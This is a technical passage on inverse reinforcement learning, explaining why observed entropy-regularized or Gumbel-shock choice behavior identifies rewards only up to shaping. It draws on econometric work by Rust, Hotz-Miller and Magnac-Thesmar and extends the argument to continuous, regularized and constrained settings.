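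## The econometric version and the choice of one reward

Economists have studied the same inverse problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their model, the agent always takes the best available action and gets no bonus for acting randomly, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the agent can see and the observer can't. A commuter who usually takes the bus might walk when the weather is good, and an observer with no record of the weather would see only that the commuter sometimes walks.

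### Random shocks in place of an entropy bonus

In each period, an agent in state s learns a shock ε_a for every action and then takes the action with the highest f(s,a) + ε_a + γE[V(s')]. In the standard version, the shocks are independent across actions and periods and have a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type I extreme value distribution:

P(ε_a ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − δ)/λ)).

The scale λ sets how widely the shocks vary, and δ = −0.577λ makes them average zero.

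The Gumbel distribution is convenient because the maximum of independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is also a Gumbel variable. Let x_a be the payoff of action a before its shock. The probability that no action's total payoff exceeds x is the product of the separate probabilities, and multiplying them adds up the inner exponentials:

Π_a exp(−exp(−(x − x_a − δ)/λ)) = exp(−exp(−(x − δ)/λ) Σ_a exp(x_a/λ)).

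This is the same distribution as for a single shock, moved up by the log-sum-exp of the payoffs. Since a single shock averages zero,

E[max_a (x_a + ε_a)] = λ log Σ_a exp(x_a/λ) = max_q {Σ_a q_a x_a + λH(q)}.

The second equality is the earlier one-state result for an entropy-regularized agent. Action a is best with the same probability as before, exp(x_a/λ) / Σ_b exp(x_b/λ). With Q(s,a) in place of x_a, both models lead to the soft Bellman equation and the soft-optimal policy. Kang concludes that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two models. If the shocks have a nonzero mean, all action values shift by the same constant and behavior stays the same.

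Kang's derivation also shows where the entropy comes from. When the agent takes action a, the shock for that action averages −λ log π(a|s). This average is larger for less likely actions, because the agent takes them only when their shocks are unusually favorable. Averaging over the agent's choices gives λH(π(·|s)). In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time, with an average shock of 0.31, and the worse one 27% of the time, with an average shock of 1.31. The average over both actions is 0.58, which equals the entropy.

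### From bus engines to non-identification

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Rust's "nested fixed point" algorithm tries different payoff parameters. For each guess, it solves the Bellman equation and then calculates the likelihood of the observed decisions.

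Solving the equation again for every guess is slow in large problems. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a way to avoid it. They proved that for any known shock distribution with a density, the choice probabilities determine the differences between action values. With Gumbel shocks, this inversion is the familiar formula Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)). It follows that

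V(s) = Q(s,b) − λ log π(b|s)

for any action b, so an analyst who knows the value of one action can work out V from how often people choose it.

Hotz and Miller applied their method to couples' contraceptive choices in a 1975 survey. One option was sterilization, which they treated as irreversible. In their simplest model, its value is the expected utility from the children a couple already has, because the couple has no further decisions to make. Given this value, the proportion of couples who choose sterilization in the next period determines the value of remaining fertile until then.

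These methods assumed that payoffs depended on a few parameters. Rust dropped that assumption in a 1994 handbook chapter and found that the choice probabilities no longer determine the payoffs. Rust (2003), in *Inverse Problems and Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Structural Models*, restates the theorem for Gumbel shocks and a fixed discount factor. If the reward f fits the choice probabilities, so does

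f(s,a) + k(s) − γE[k(s')]

for any function k of the state. This is shaping with potential −k, five years before Ng, Harada and Russell published their theorem on it. Rust's proof uses the Hotz–Miller inversion. Choice probabilities determine the action values in each state up to a common amount k(s), and the Bellman equation assigns one reward to each resulting set of action values. The same reasoning rules out any other compatible rewards.

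Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed exactly how much information is missing. They studied two periods, noting that the argument extends to any finite number, and allowed any known shock distribution. Their Proposition 2 takes γ as given and fixes the current payoff of a reference action b in every state and its value in every second-period state. Exactly one set of current payoffs for the other actions then fits the choice probabilities. Different assumptions about b lead to different payoffs that fit equally well.

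With Gumbel shocks, choosing these quantities for b is equivalent to choosing v. The value of b in the second period determines

v(1,s') = Q_1(s',b) − λ log π_1(b|s'),

and the current payoff of b then determines

v(0,s) = f(0,s,b) − λ log π_0(b|s) + γE_b[v(1,s')],

where E_b is the average over the next states that follow b. Proposition 2 is therefore a two-period version of the finite-horizon theorem. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the infinite-horizon shaping theorem as well, but they did not state their result in that form. Rust's chapter is the closer precedent.

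Magnac and Thesmar also found a quantity that doesn't depend on any assumption about b. Compare two plans: take a now and b next period, or take b in both periods. After that, the agent chooses freely under either plan. The difference in expected value, which they call the current value of a, is

U(s) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) + γλ(E_a[log π(b|s')] − E_b[log π(b|s')]).

Everything on the right comes from the policy, λ, γ and the transition probabilities.

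The same quantity can help determine the discount factor. *Identifying the Discount Factor* (2016) credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing that this is possible when some feature of the state affects future utility but not the current value. For Gumbel shocks, suppose that U is the same in two states. Setting the two expressions for U equal gives a linear equation in γ, which has one solution unless the terms multiplying γ are equal. The observer has to justify the assumption about U from outside knowledge, since the choices alone are consistent with any γ.

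### What the 2021 papers added

By 2002, economists knew that shaping leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, why it is the only ambiguity in the reward, and how many numbers an analyst would have to supply to resolve it. Magnac and Thesmar also cite a 1993 proof by Charles Manski that for any dynamic model, some static model (γ = 0) fits the same choices. With Gumbel shocks, the static payoffs are λ log π(a|s) plus any function of the state, so the simplest compatible reward also had a counterpart in economics.

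Cao and colleagues stated the result for agents with an entropy bonus. Their formula gives every compatible reward directly from the policy, whereas Rust's starts from a reward that already fits. They also show that the free function is the agent's soft value function, and their proof doesn't use random shocks. Their work clarifies the result and improves its proof more than it sets a new limit on what behavior reveals.

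Magnac and Thesmar treated time as part of the state, so payoffs could differ freely between periods. Cao et al. and Kim et al. went further by giving conditions for recovering a reward that stays constant over time. They used the way a policy changes before a deadline to separate immediate rewards from future ones. Kim et al. added the graph tests for deterministic environments, and Cao et al. also studied what a second environment can reveal.

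### Equations that pick out one reward

Because every compatible reward corresponds to one function v, an analyst who wants a single reward needs one condition for each state. The usual condition in economics is that the payoff of a reference action is known, for example that doing nothing pays zero. If f(s,b) = g(s), the formula for compatible rewards gives

v(s) = g(s) − λ log π(b|s) + γE_b[v(s')].

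This is an ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that always takes b and collects g(s) − λ log π(b|s) in each state. Since γ is below 1, it has exactly one solution. The analyst substitutes that solution into the formula for f to get the rewards for the other actions. The reference action can differ between states.

Rust describes an even simpler case, in which a firm can close permanently and sell its equipment at an observable price. The value of closing, Q(s,b), is then known, so v(s) = Q(s,b) − λ log π(b|s) can be computed without solving another equation.

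Sometimes an average is easier to justify than the payoff of one action. Van der Laan and colleagues assume that the average reward in each state is known for some reference policy ν:

Σ_a ν(a|s) f(s,a) = g(s).

Averaging the formula for compatible rewards in the same way gives

v(s) = g(s) − λ Σ_a ν(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ Σ_a ν(a|s) E_a[v(s')].

If ν always takes b, this reduces to the reference-action equation. A uniform ν with g = 0 makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. The analyst could also estimate g from a second dataset. For example, suppose the reward is a measurable health outcome, and separate records list the conditions and outcomes of patients treated under the observed physicians' policy. Then ν = π, and g(s) is the average outcome for condition s.

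*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses the same condition for estimation. It first estimates the policy by classification, then learns action values under ν by regression. In its experiments, this method remained accurate as the number of actions grew. However, an earlier method that relied on one reference action did worse when that action was rare, because log π(b|s) was then hard to estimate.

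The least-squares representative in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* needs no payoff data. It is the compatible reward with the smallest average square. Let ρ(s,a) be the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent is in s and takes a. Then v minimizes

Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) (λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE_a[v(s')])².

Setting the derivative with respect to each v(x) to zero gives one linear equation per state:

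Σ_a ρ(x,a) f(x,a) = γ Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) T(x|s,a) f(s,a).

Here f is the reward that v produces. Adding these equations over all x shows that the long-run average of f equals γ times itself, so it must be zero. The minimizer is unique, and computing it does not magnify the mean-square error under ρ of the estimated log-probabilities. These properties make the minimizer statistically attractive, but there is no particular reason for an agent's true rewards to be as small as possible.

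### Using log-probabilities as rewards

The last option is the pseudo-reward λ log π(a|s), which comes from setting v = 0. It corresponds to ν = π and g(s) = −λH(π(·|s)) in the equation for average rewards.

With rewards of this form, IRL becomes the same task as fitting the policy. Many IRL methods look for a reward under which the recorded behavior is as close as possible to optimal. For each candidate reward, they calculate the highest total any policy could achieve, including entropy bonuses, and subtract the average total reward along the recorded trajectories. They choose the reward with the smallest difference.

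Suppose each candidate has the form λ log p_t(a|s), where p is some policy with full support. The highest achievable total is zero, because the soft value function of such a reward is zero everywhere. For one trajectory, the difference is therefore

0 − Σ_t λ log p_t(a_t|s_t),

which is λ times the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions. Minimizing it over p is maximum likelihood estimation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this equivalence for finite horizons without discounting. It holds for any amount of data, even when transitions are random.

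An analyst who searches over all rewards λ log p for some class of policies thus learns exactly what they would learn from behavioral cloning, which fits a policy in that class directly to the recorded actions. Knowledge of the environment doesn't help here, though it can if the analyst restricts the rewards in some other way, such as requiring them to be weighted sums of a few features. For those classes, the two methods still agree given perfect knowledge of the agent's behavior. With limited data, they can differ if transitions are random, because the calculation is affected by which transitions happened to be recorded.

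### One policy under several normalizations

In the earlier infinite-horizon example, an agent stays in state A with probability 0.8 and in state B with probability 0.5, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. Suppose one analyst assumes that staying always pays zero. The equation for v(A) is

v(A) = −log 0.8 + 0.5v(A),

so v(A) = 0.446, and similarly v(B) = −log 0.5 + 0.5v(B) = 1.386. A second analyst assumes instead that switching pays zero, which gives two linked equations:

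v(A) = −log 0.2 + 0.5v(B) and v(B) = −log 0.5 + 0.5v(A).

Their solution is v(A) = 2.608 and v(B) = 1.997. The table shows the rewards under both assumptions, along with those that average zero across the two actions in each state and the least-squares rewards:

| Reward for | Staying pays 0 | Switching pays 0 | Rewards in each state average 0 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in A | 0 | 1.081 | 0.637 | 0.366 |
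| Switching from A to B | −1.856 | 0 | −0.637 | −0.902 |
| Staying in B | 0 | 0.305 | 0.056 | −0.222 |
| Switching from B to A | 0.470 | 0 | −0.056 | −0.340 |

The first two analysts disagree about which action has the higher immediate reward in B. One concludes that the reward for switching is 0.470 higher than for staying, and the other that it is 0.305 lower. They also disagree about which state is more valuable.

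Both sets of rewards nevertheless produce the observed behavior. For the first analyst, the action values in A are 0 + 0.5 × 0.446 = 0.223 for staying and −1.856 + 0.5 × 1.386 = −1.163 for switching. For the second, they are 1.081 + 0.5 × 2.608 = 2.385 and 0.5 × 1.997 = 0.999. The difference is 1.386 for both, which makes staying four times as likely as switching. In B, both actions have a value of 0.693 for the first analyst and 1.304 for the second, so the agent is equally likely to choose either.

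### Whether a normalization is an assumption about the agent

Kang calls the reference-action condition a normalization rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is true of preferences between policies in the observed environment, but the condition can be false as a claim about immediate rewards. For example, setting the payoff of "no treatment" to zero in every state assumes that an untreated patient is as well off when severely ill as when healthy.

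In a static model, assuming that the reward for not treating is always zero would be harmless for comparing treatments, because choice probabilities determine the reward differences within each state. Magnac and Thesmar point out that this is no longer true when choices affect the future. If the assumption is wrong, part of the benefit of later good health can appear as an immediate reward for treatment.

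If the analyst assumes f(s,b) = 0, always taking b gives a total reward of zero from every state. The recovered reward for a is therefore the difference in total reward between taking a once followed by b forever and taking b forever. Shaping doesn't change this difference, so it is the same under the agent's true reward. If the second analyst's rewards are the true ones, switching from B and then staying in A forever gives a total of 0.5 × 1.081/(1 − 0.5) = 1.081, while staying in B forever gives 0.305/(1 − 0.5) = 0.611. The difference of 0.470 is the first analyst's reward for switching from B, so that reward correctly measures a long-run advantage rather than an immediate payoff.

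An analyst who only needs to compare policies does not have to choose among the compatible rewards, since they all agree on those comparisons. Van der Laan and colleagues use the pseudo-reward to make these comparisons and to predict how the agent would act at a different temperature in the same environment. To estimate these quantities from limited data, they first calculate them from an estimated policy and estimated transition probabilities, then add a correction for the leading effect of errors in those estimates. This gives valid confidence intervals even when the estimates come from flexible machine-learning methods, provided those methods are accurate enough.

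Magnac and Thesmar's current value is another quantity of this kind. In the two-state example, let staying be the reference action. The current value of switching from B is

log(0.5/0.5) + 0.5(log 0.8 − log 0.5) = 0.235

under every column of the table. Both analysts would agree that it is better to switch now and stay next period than to stay in both.

The immediate rewards still depend on the normalization, and so do coefficients economists calculate from them, such as the cost of replacing an engine in Rust's model of Zurcher's decisions.

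## Continuous states and actions

Many states and actions are continuous quantities, such as a patient's blood pressure or the angle of a steering wheel. The formula for compatible rewards looks the same as before:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

The expectation is now an integral over next states, and π(a|s) is a probability density. The continuous case is more complicated because a density depends on how we measure actions, v can grow without limit, and the agent takes any particular action with probability zero.

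### Entropy for continuous actions

For a density q, the entropy is H(q) = −∫ q(a) log q(a) da, and the soft value function becomes

V(s) = λ log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) da.

The optimal policy is still exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), but it is now a probability density. Suppose an agent in a single state picks a number a between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of a, with λ = 1. The optimal density is proportional to exp(a) and rises from 0.58 at a = 0 to 1.58 at a = 1. The value is log(e − 1) = 0.54, which is below the largest reward, 1. With finitely many actions, the value can't be below the largest reward because entropy is never negative. On this interval, entropy is at most zero, which it reaches when the choice is uniform.

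If actions can be any real number, entropy has no upper limit. An agent with a constant reward would always gain by spreading its actions more widely, so it has no optimal policy. A soft-optimal policy exists only if the reward falls off fast enough to keep the integral that normalizes the policy finite.

The integral also treats intervals of equal length as equally large. A reference measure makes this choice explicit by assigning a size to each set of actions, and we define densities and entropy relative to it. For example, if a driver chooses a speed x, one observer might use a reference measure uniform in x and another might use one uniform in log x. The second observer's density is x times the first's, so the second infers a reward that is higher by λ log x. With λ = 1, they disagree by 0.69 about how much better 60 km/h is than 30 km/h. Changing units from kilometers to miles only adds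 a constant to the inferred reward, but in general the observer has to know the agent's reference measure as well as λ and γ.

*A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues, 2023) covers a very general class of spaces that includes finite sets and the real line. When rewards are bounded and the reference measure is a probability distribution, there is a unique optimal policy, with the density given above. The rewards and transition probabilities don't have to be continuous, because the contraction argument works for bounded functions.

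### A linear-quadratic example

Cao and colleagues work out a case from control engineering in which the reward is quadratic, the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the policy is a normal distribution. For a simple version, let s be the deviation from a target, with

s' = s + a + noise and γ = 0.9.

An observer finds that the agent's action has mean −0.5s and variance λ, so on average the agent halves the deviation at each step. Up to a constant, λ log π(a|s) is −½(a + 0.5s)², which is the reward for v = 0.

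Now let v(s) = β₂s² + β₁s + β₀. The average of v over next states is β₂(s + a)² + β₁(s + a) plus a constant, so the compatible rewards are

f(s,a) = −½(a + 0.5s)² + β₂(s² − 0.9(s + a)²) + β₁(0.1s − 0.9a) + constant.

The variance of the noise affects only the constant, so the observer doesn't need to know it. Here are three of these rewards, all with β₁ = 0:

| β₂ | Coefficient of s² | Coefficient of sa | Coefficient of a² |
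|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.278 | −0.153 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.075 | −4.1 | −2.3 |

The second reward, −0.153s² − 0.25a², penalizes deviations and effort separately. To verify it, try V(s) = −0.278s², leaving out constants. The discounted value of the next state is −0.25(s + a)², so

Q(s,a) = −0.153s² − 0.25a² − 0.25(s + a)² = −½(a + 0.5s)² − 0.278s².

The first term gives a normal distribution with mean −0.5s and variance λ, as observed. The second term doesn't depend on a, so the log-integral leaves it unchanged, giving V(s) = −0.278s².

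In the third row, the soft value is 2s², so it increases with distance from the target. The agent still moves toward the target because doing so gives a high immediate reward.

The general theorem in Cao and colleagues also allows noise that grows with the state or action. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) shows that the optimal value function is still quadratic in this case. If the observer knows that the reward is quadratic, only β₂, β₁ and a constant remain free. A quadratic in s and a has six coefficients, and the policy supplies three numbers (the slope and intercept of its mean, and its variance), which leaves three unknowns. With n state variables, a quadratic v has n(n + 1)/2 + n + 1 coefficients, or 66 for n = 10. Without the restriction to quadratics, v could be almost any function of the state.

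Further assumptions about the reward can determine β₂. If the reward has no sa term, as engineers often assume, then β₂ must be −0.278 in this example. The reward here cannot depend only on the state. With no penalty on actions, the agent would correct the whole deviation at once, so its mean action would be −s.

*Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (Zhu, Gao and Li, 2026) solves the forward problem for rewards without an sa term, and proves that a Gaussian policy is optimal among all random policies that keep the state from growing too fast. For a reward −qs² − ra² in this environment, with V(s) = −Ps² plus a constant, its formulas give a mean action of −(γP/M)s and a variance of λ/(2M), where M = r + γP. With r = 0.25 and P = 0.278, M is 0.5, which confirms the mean of −0.5s and the variance of λ.

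In these formulas, the scale of the reward affects only the variance. Multiplying q and r by 10 multiplies P and M by 10, so the mean action stays the same but the variance falls to a tenth.

### A sign error in the linear terms

In the theorem as Cao and colleagues print it, the contribution of β₁ to the coefficient of s is −β₁(γμ_s + 1), where μ_s is the effect of the current state on the next one. The correct factor is γμ_s − 1, since v(s) contributes β₁s and −γE[v(s')] contributes −γβ₁μ_s s. (Their constant term also lacks a factor of γ, which has no effect on behavior.)

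In the example, μ_s = 1, so β₁ = 1 adds 0.1s − 0.9a to the reward. Moving one unit to the right lowers the reward by 0.9 now and raises it by 0.1 at every later step. The later gains have a discounted total of 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, which cancels the loss, so the agent has no reason to change its behavior. The printed formula would instead add −1.9s − 0.9a. Moving right would lower the reward both now and later, and the mean action would shift from −0.5s to −0.5s − 3.27. The same factor appears in the paper's condition for learning from a second agent and needs the same correction.

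### Value functions that grow without limit

Cao and colleagues assume that the agent can't obtain an infinite expected reward, but this conflicts with their theorem, which allows β₂ to be any real number. For example, β₂ = −0.5 gives the reward −0.175s² + 0.4sa − 0.05a². An agent whose actions are centered on a = s doubles the deviation at each step and receives a reward of about 0.175s². This reward roughly quadruples every step, while discounting reduces it by only 10%, so the total is infinite. The observed policy is therefore not optimal for this reward, even though v(s) = −0.5s² solves the soft Bellman equation.

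Shaping normally preserves the policy because the final potential, γⁿΦ(s_n), goes to zero. This always holds for a bounded potential, but here the potential is −β₂s², and γⁿs_n² can grow if the agent moves away from the target fast enough. Under the reward −½(a + 0.5s)², reaching a distant state s_n lowers the total reward by at least about 0.43γⁿs_n². If β₂ is negative, shaping adds |β₂|γⁿs_n². The observed policy is therefore optimal for any β₂ above about −0.43, but below that the agent gets more total reward by moving away.

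The contraction argument shows uniqueness only among functions whose difference is bounded. Among unbounded functions, the soft Bellman equation can have several solutions. For the reward −½(a + 0.5s)², one solution is constant and another is 0.43s² plus a constant. The second corresponds to a policy that, on average, multiplies the deviation by 2.2 at each step.

Zhu and colleagues exclude such policies by requiring γᵗE[1 + s_t²] to go to zero. If the agent can choose only among policies that meet this condition, a quadratic potential shifts all their totals by the same amount, so every β₂ is compatible. The observer therefore needs to know whether the agent could have chosen a policy that violates the condition.

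### States and actions that never occur

If the reward for exactly a = 0 rose by 1,000 and all other rewards stayed the same, a soft-optimal agent with continuous actions would behave as before. It chooses exactly 0 with probability zero, and giving any single action a positive probability would make its entropy minus infinity.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a general theorem that allows for such changes. It covers Borel spaces, which include finite sets, intervals and the real line, and it assumes a finite horizon, bounded rewards and a reference measure of finite total size. (The linear-quadratic example doesn't meet these assumptions.) Two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by

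- a shaping term, plus
- a function that is zero, with probability one, at every state and action the agent visits.

The proof applies the earlier subtraction argument only to states and actions that the agent visits, since the two policies must have the same density there. The rewards can therefore differ by more than shaping only at states and actions that the agent never visits. Conversely, changing the reward at unvisited pairs adds nothing to the expected total, so it doesn't affect which distribution of trajectories is optimal.

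The choice of reward doesn't affect which events have probability zero. Every soft-optimal policy here has a positive density for every action, so those events depend only on the starting distribution, the transition probabilities and the reference measure.

In finite problems, a soft-optimal agent takes every action with positive probability, but there may still be states it can't reach. The original theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy in all states, whereas behavior reveals it only in the states the agent reaches. For example, the earlier two-state environment could have a third state C, with actions that lead from C to A or B but none that lead to C. If the agent starts in A, both rewards in C can be any numbers. The rewards in A and B are no more ambiguous than before, because the agent can't get from either of them to C.

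Each unreachable state thus leaves |A| rewards undetermined instead of one potential. With 5 actions and 100 states, 10 of them unreachable, there are 90 + 50 = 140 undetermined values instead of 100. The problem is more common if rewards can change over time, because the agent must then be able to reach each state at each time step. For example, if every run begins in the same state, the first-step rewards in all other states are completely undetermined.

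An observer with access to a trained agent's program could learn what it would do in C. Knowing the policy in every state would again leave only shaping undetermined, but only if the agent is soft-optimal in C too. A policy can maximize the expected total from its usual starting state while acting arbitrarily in C, and training that never reaches C does not select for good actions there.

### Infinite horizons and average squares

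*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* gives a version for an infinite horizon, with continuous states and finitely many actions. It requires v² to have a finite average over the agent's long-run distribution of states, rather than requiring v to be bounded. The formula for compatible rewards is the same, and the policies have to match only in almost every state under that distribution. A state that the agent visits only once has a long-run frequency of zero, so it counts as unvisited.

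Different choices of v still give different rewards. If two choices differ by m in root mean square, their rewards differ by at least (1 − γ)m, because averaging over next states can't increase the mean square in the long run. This is the average version of the earlier bound on the largest difference, and it also makes the least-squares reward unique.

The proof shows that v solves the soft Bellman equation but doesn't rule out other solutions, so it also needs a limit on how fast v grows. For example, suppose an agent on an infinite line moves one unit per step, toward the origin 80% of the time. It rarely strays far, so v(s) = −1.2^|s| has a finite average square. But with γ = 0.9, an agent with the resulting reward could walk away from the origin forever, and its total discounted reward after n steps would grow like (0.9 × 1.2)ⁿ = 1.08ⁿ.

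## Which features of the agent's objective the theorem needs

So far, the agent has maximized exponentially discounted reward plus an entropy bonus, with no limits on what it may do. We can test how much the theorem depends on each part of this objective by replacing the parts one at a time.

### Other penalties for predictable behavior

Suppose the agent's objective subtracts a penalty Ω(π(·|s)) from the reward at every step, where Ω is a strictly convex function of the action probabilities. The entropy bonus is the case Ω = −λH. Strict convexity makes the optimal policy unique.

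In a single state with payoffs x_a, the best achievable value is

Ω*(x) = max_q {Σ_a q_a x_a − Ω(q)}.

This function is Ω*, the convex conjugate of Ω, and for entropy it is the log-sum-exp. Raising x_a by a small amount raises the best value by q_a times that amount, so the optimal probabilities are the gradient of Ω*. In a full MDP, V(s) = Ω*(Q(s,·)) and π(·|s) = ∇Ω*(Q(s,·)). Adding c to every payoff adds c to Ω*, so the contraction argument still gives a unique solution.

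To recover the payoffs from the probabilities, write ∂_aΩ for the derivative of Ω with respect to q_a. If every action has positive probability, x_a − ∂_aΩ(q) must be the same number η for all actions, because otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from one to another. Averaging over actions gives

Ω*(x) = η + Σ_b q_b ∂_bΩ(q) − Ω(q).

Eliminating η, with Q(s,a) in place of x_a, leads to Q(s,a) − V(s) = t(s,a), where

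t(s,a) = ∂_aΩ(π) − Σ_b π(b|s) ∂_bΩ(π) + Ω(π).

The compatible rewards are therefore

f(s,a) = t(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

For entropy, t(s,a) is λ log π(a|s), as before. The policy determines t, so any two compatible rewards differ only by shaping. Every function v gives a compatible reward, because Ω*(t) = 0 and adding v(s) to every action value at s changes the conjugate from 0 to v(s).

Rolland and colleagues give a shorter version of this argument in an appendix, but their formula has ∂_aΩ alone in place of t. For entropy, the missing terms add up to a constant, which doesn't affect behavior. For other penalties, such as the squared norm Ω(q) = ½Σ_a q_a², their sum can vary between states. In the earlier infinite-horizon example, γ = 0.5 and the agent stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. With the squared-norm penalty and v = 0, the correct rewards are 0.46 for staying in A, −0.14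 for leaving it, and 0.25 for both actions in B. The shorter formula gives 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. An agent with those rewards would stay with probability 0.83 in A and 0.47 in B. The error doesn't affect their conclusion about identification, since t cancels when we subtract one compatible reward from another.

The full expression for t comes from *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) proved in a different way that t is a compatible reward. If f = t, the agent's expected reward minus its penalty in each state is zero when it copies the observed policy and negative when it does anything else, so copying is optimal. The formula is convenient because it requires only Ω and its derivatives, whereas a closed formula for the policy in terms of Q is known for only a few penalties. Jeon and colleagues showed that shaping t gives further compatible rewards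 but did not prove that there are no others. The derivation above rules out others when every action has positive probability.

### Policies that never take some actions

A soft-optimal agent with an entropy bonus takes every action with positive probability, but not every penalty guarantees this. With the squared-norm penalty and two actions, an agent whose payoffs differ by Δ chooses the better one with probability (1 + Δ)/2 if Δ is below 1, and always chooses it if Δ is 1 or more. The table compares this penalty with the entropy bonus at λ = 1 and with Ω(q) = −2Σ_a √q_a.

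| Payoff gap | Entropy | Square root | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.665 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.780 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.972 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.992 | 1 |

An observer who knows the probabilities exactly can distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 10 under the first two penalties, but under the squared norm all gaps of 1 or more produce the same probabilities.

The difference comes from how each penalty changes when an action's probability q_a is close to zero. With entropy, the derivative is λ(log q_a + 1), which goes to minus infinity as q_a approaches zero. Raising q_a slightly above zero therefore reduces the penalty so steeply that the agent gives every action some probability, however large the finite payoff gap. The derivative of the squared norm is q_a, which is close to zero there, so the agent gains little from trying a bad action.

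*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) generalizes this to a condition on the penalty. If the penalty's gradient grows without limit as the policy approaches the boundary, where some action has probability zero, the agent takes every action and the reward is identified up to shaping. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) calls such penalties steep. Entropy is steep, as is relative entropy, which penalizes departures from a reference policy. The square-root penalty is also steep, so the theorem doesn't depend on logarithms. The squared norm is not steep, and neither is sparse Tsallis entropy, which is the same penalty up to scale and a constant.

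Without steepness, the set of compatible rewards can be larger. For a differentiable penalty it is

f(s,a) = t(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s')] − m(s,a),

where m(s,a) is zero for actions that the agent takes and can be any nonnegative number for the rest. In other words, making an unused action worse never changes behavior. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, two actions have payoffs of 0 and 2. The entropy-regularized agent takes the better one with probability 0.88, which reveals the gap of 2. The agent with the squared-norm penalty always takes it, which reveals only that the gap is at least 1.

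The observer can then no longer rank all policies by expected reward. They can still calculate an upper limit on how much better a policy that takes unused actions could be than the observed one, because m only lowers that policy's total. Setting Ω = 0 makes t zero and gives the rewards for which the observed policy is optimal in the ordinary sense.

Full support alone is not enough either. Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions 90% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. It takes the better action with probability 0.95 whether the gap between their values is 0.1 or 100. An observer who assumed an entropy bonus with λ = 1 would always infer a gap of 2.94. Rolland and colleagues exclude such agents because their probabilities contain no information about the size of the gap.

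### Safety constraints

An agent may also face constraints. For example, a delivery robot might be allowed to spend only a small fraction of its time in a pedestrian area. We can model such a constraint by assigning a cost c(s,a) to each state and action and requiring the agent's expected discounted total cost to stay within a limit.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under mild conditions, a constrained agent with a strictly convex penalty acts exactly like an unconstrained agent with reward f − ξc, where c is the constrained cost and ξ ≥ 0 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is zero if the agent's total cost is below the limit, and may be positive if the constraint is active, meaning that the total cost equals the limit.

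For an entropy-regularized agent, applying the original theorem to f − ξc gives

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')] + ξc(s,a).

The observer doesn't know ξ, and any nonnegative value fits if the constraint is active. Raising the reward for costly behavior would normally lead to more of it, but the agent is already at its limit. Each active constraint adds its own cost function to the formula. Unlike a shaping term, this term can have only one sign, because lowering the reward for costly behavior far enough would make the agent do less of it than the limit allows.

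In the simplest example, an agent with λ = 1 chooses between payoffs of 0 and 2 but may take the better action at most 75% of the time. Without this limit it would choose that action 88% of the time, so it chooses it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who ignored the limit would infer a payoff gap of log 3, or about 1.10, while one who knew about it could conclude only that the gap is at least that large. The true gap is larger by ξ = 0.90, which the policy doesn't reveal.

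Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the consequences in a simulated 6-by-6 grid. The true reward was 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere, and the agent could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted zones. They recovered rewards from the agent's exact behavior with and without taking the limits into account, then computed the best policy for each recovered reward. The table shows how far these policies fell short of the optimum under the true reward. The shortfalls include the entropy bonus and are averaged over discounted time.

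| Method | Cells that could have a reward | Loss with the limits in place | Loss after removing the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for limits | Edge cells | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| Accounts for limits | All cells | Below 0.000001 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores limits | Edge cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores limits | All cells | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The method that ignores the limits has to attribute the agent's avoidance of the restricted zones to the agent's reward. With rewards allowed in every cell, it can explain the avoidance fairly well while the limits remain, but it wrongly predicts that the agent will keep avoiding the zones once they are open. Accounting for the limits and allowing rewards only in edge cells works best because no shaping term or multiple of the costs fits that restriction, so the policy determines the reward exactly. This depends on the true reward being in edge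 cells, where the researchers had placed it.

### Discounting that changes the agent's plans

Exponential discounting is the only form of discounting under which waiting never changes how an agent ranks two future plans. Experiments in psychology and economics suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), and that they sometimes reverse their preferences as a reward gets closer.

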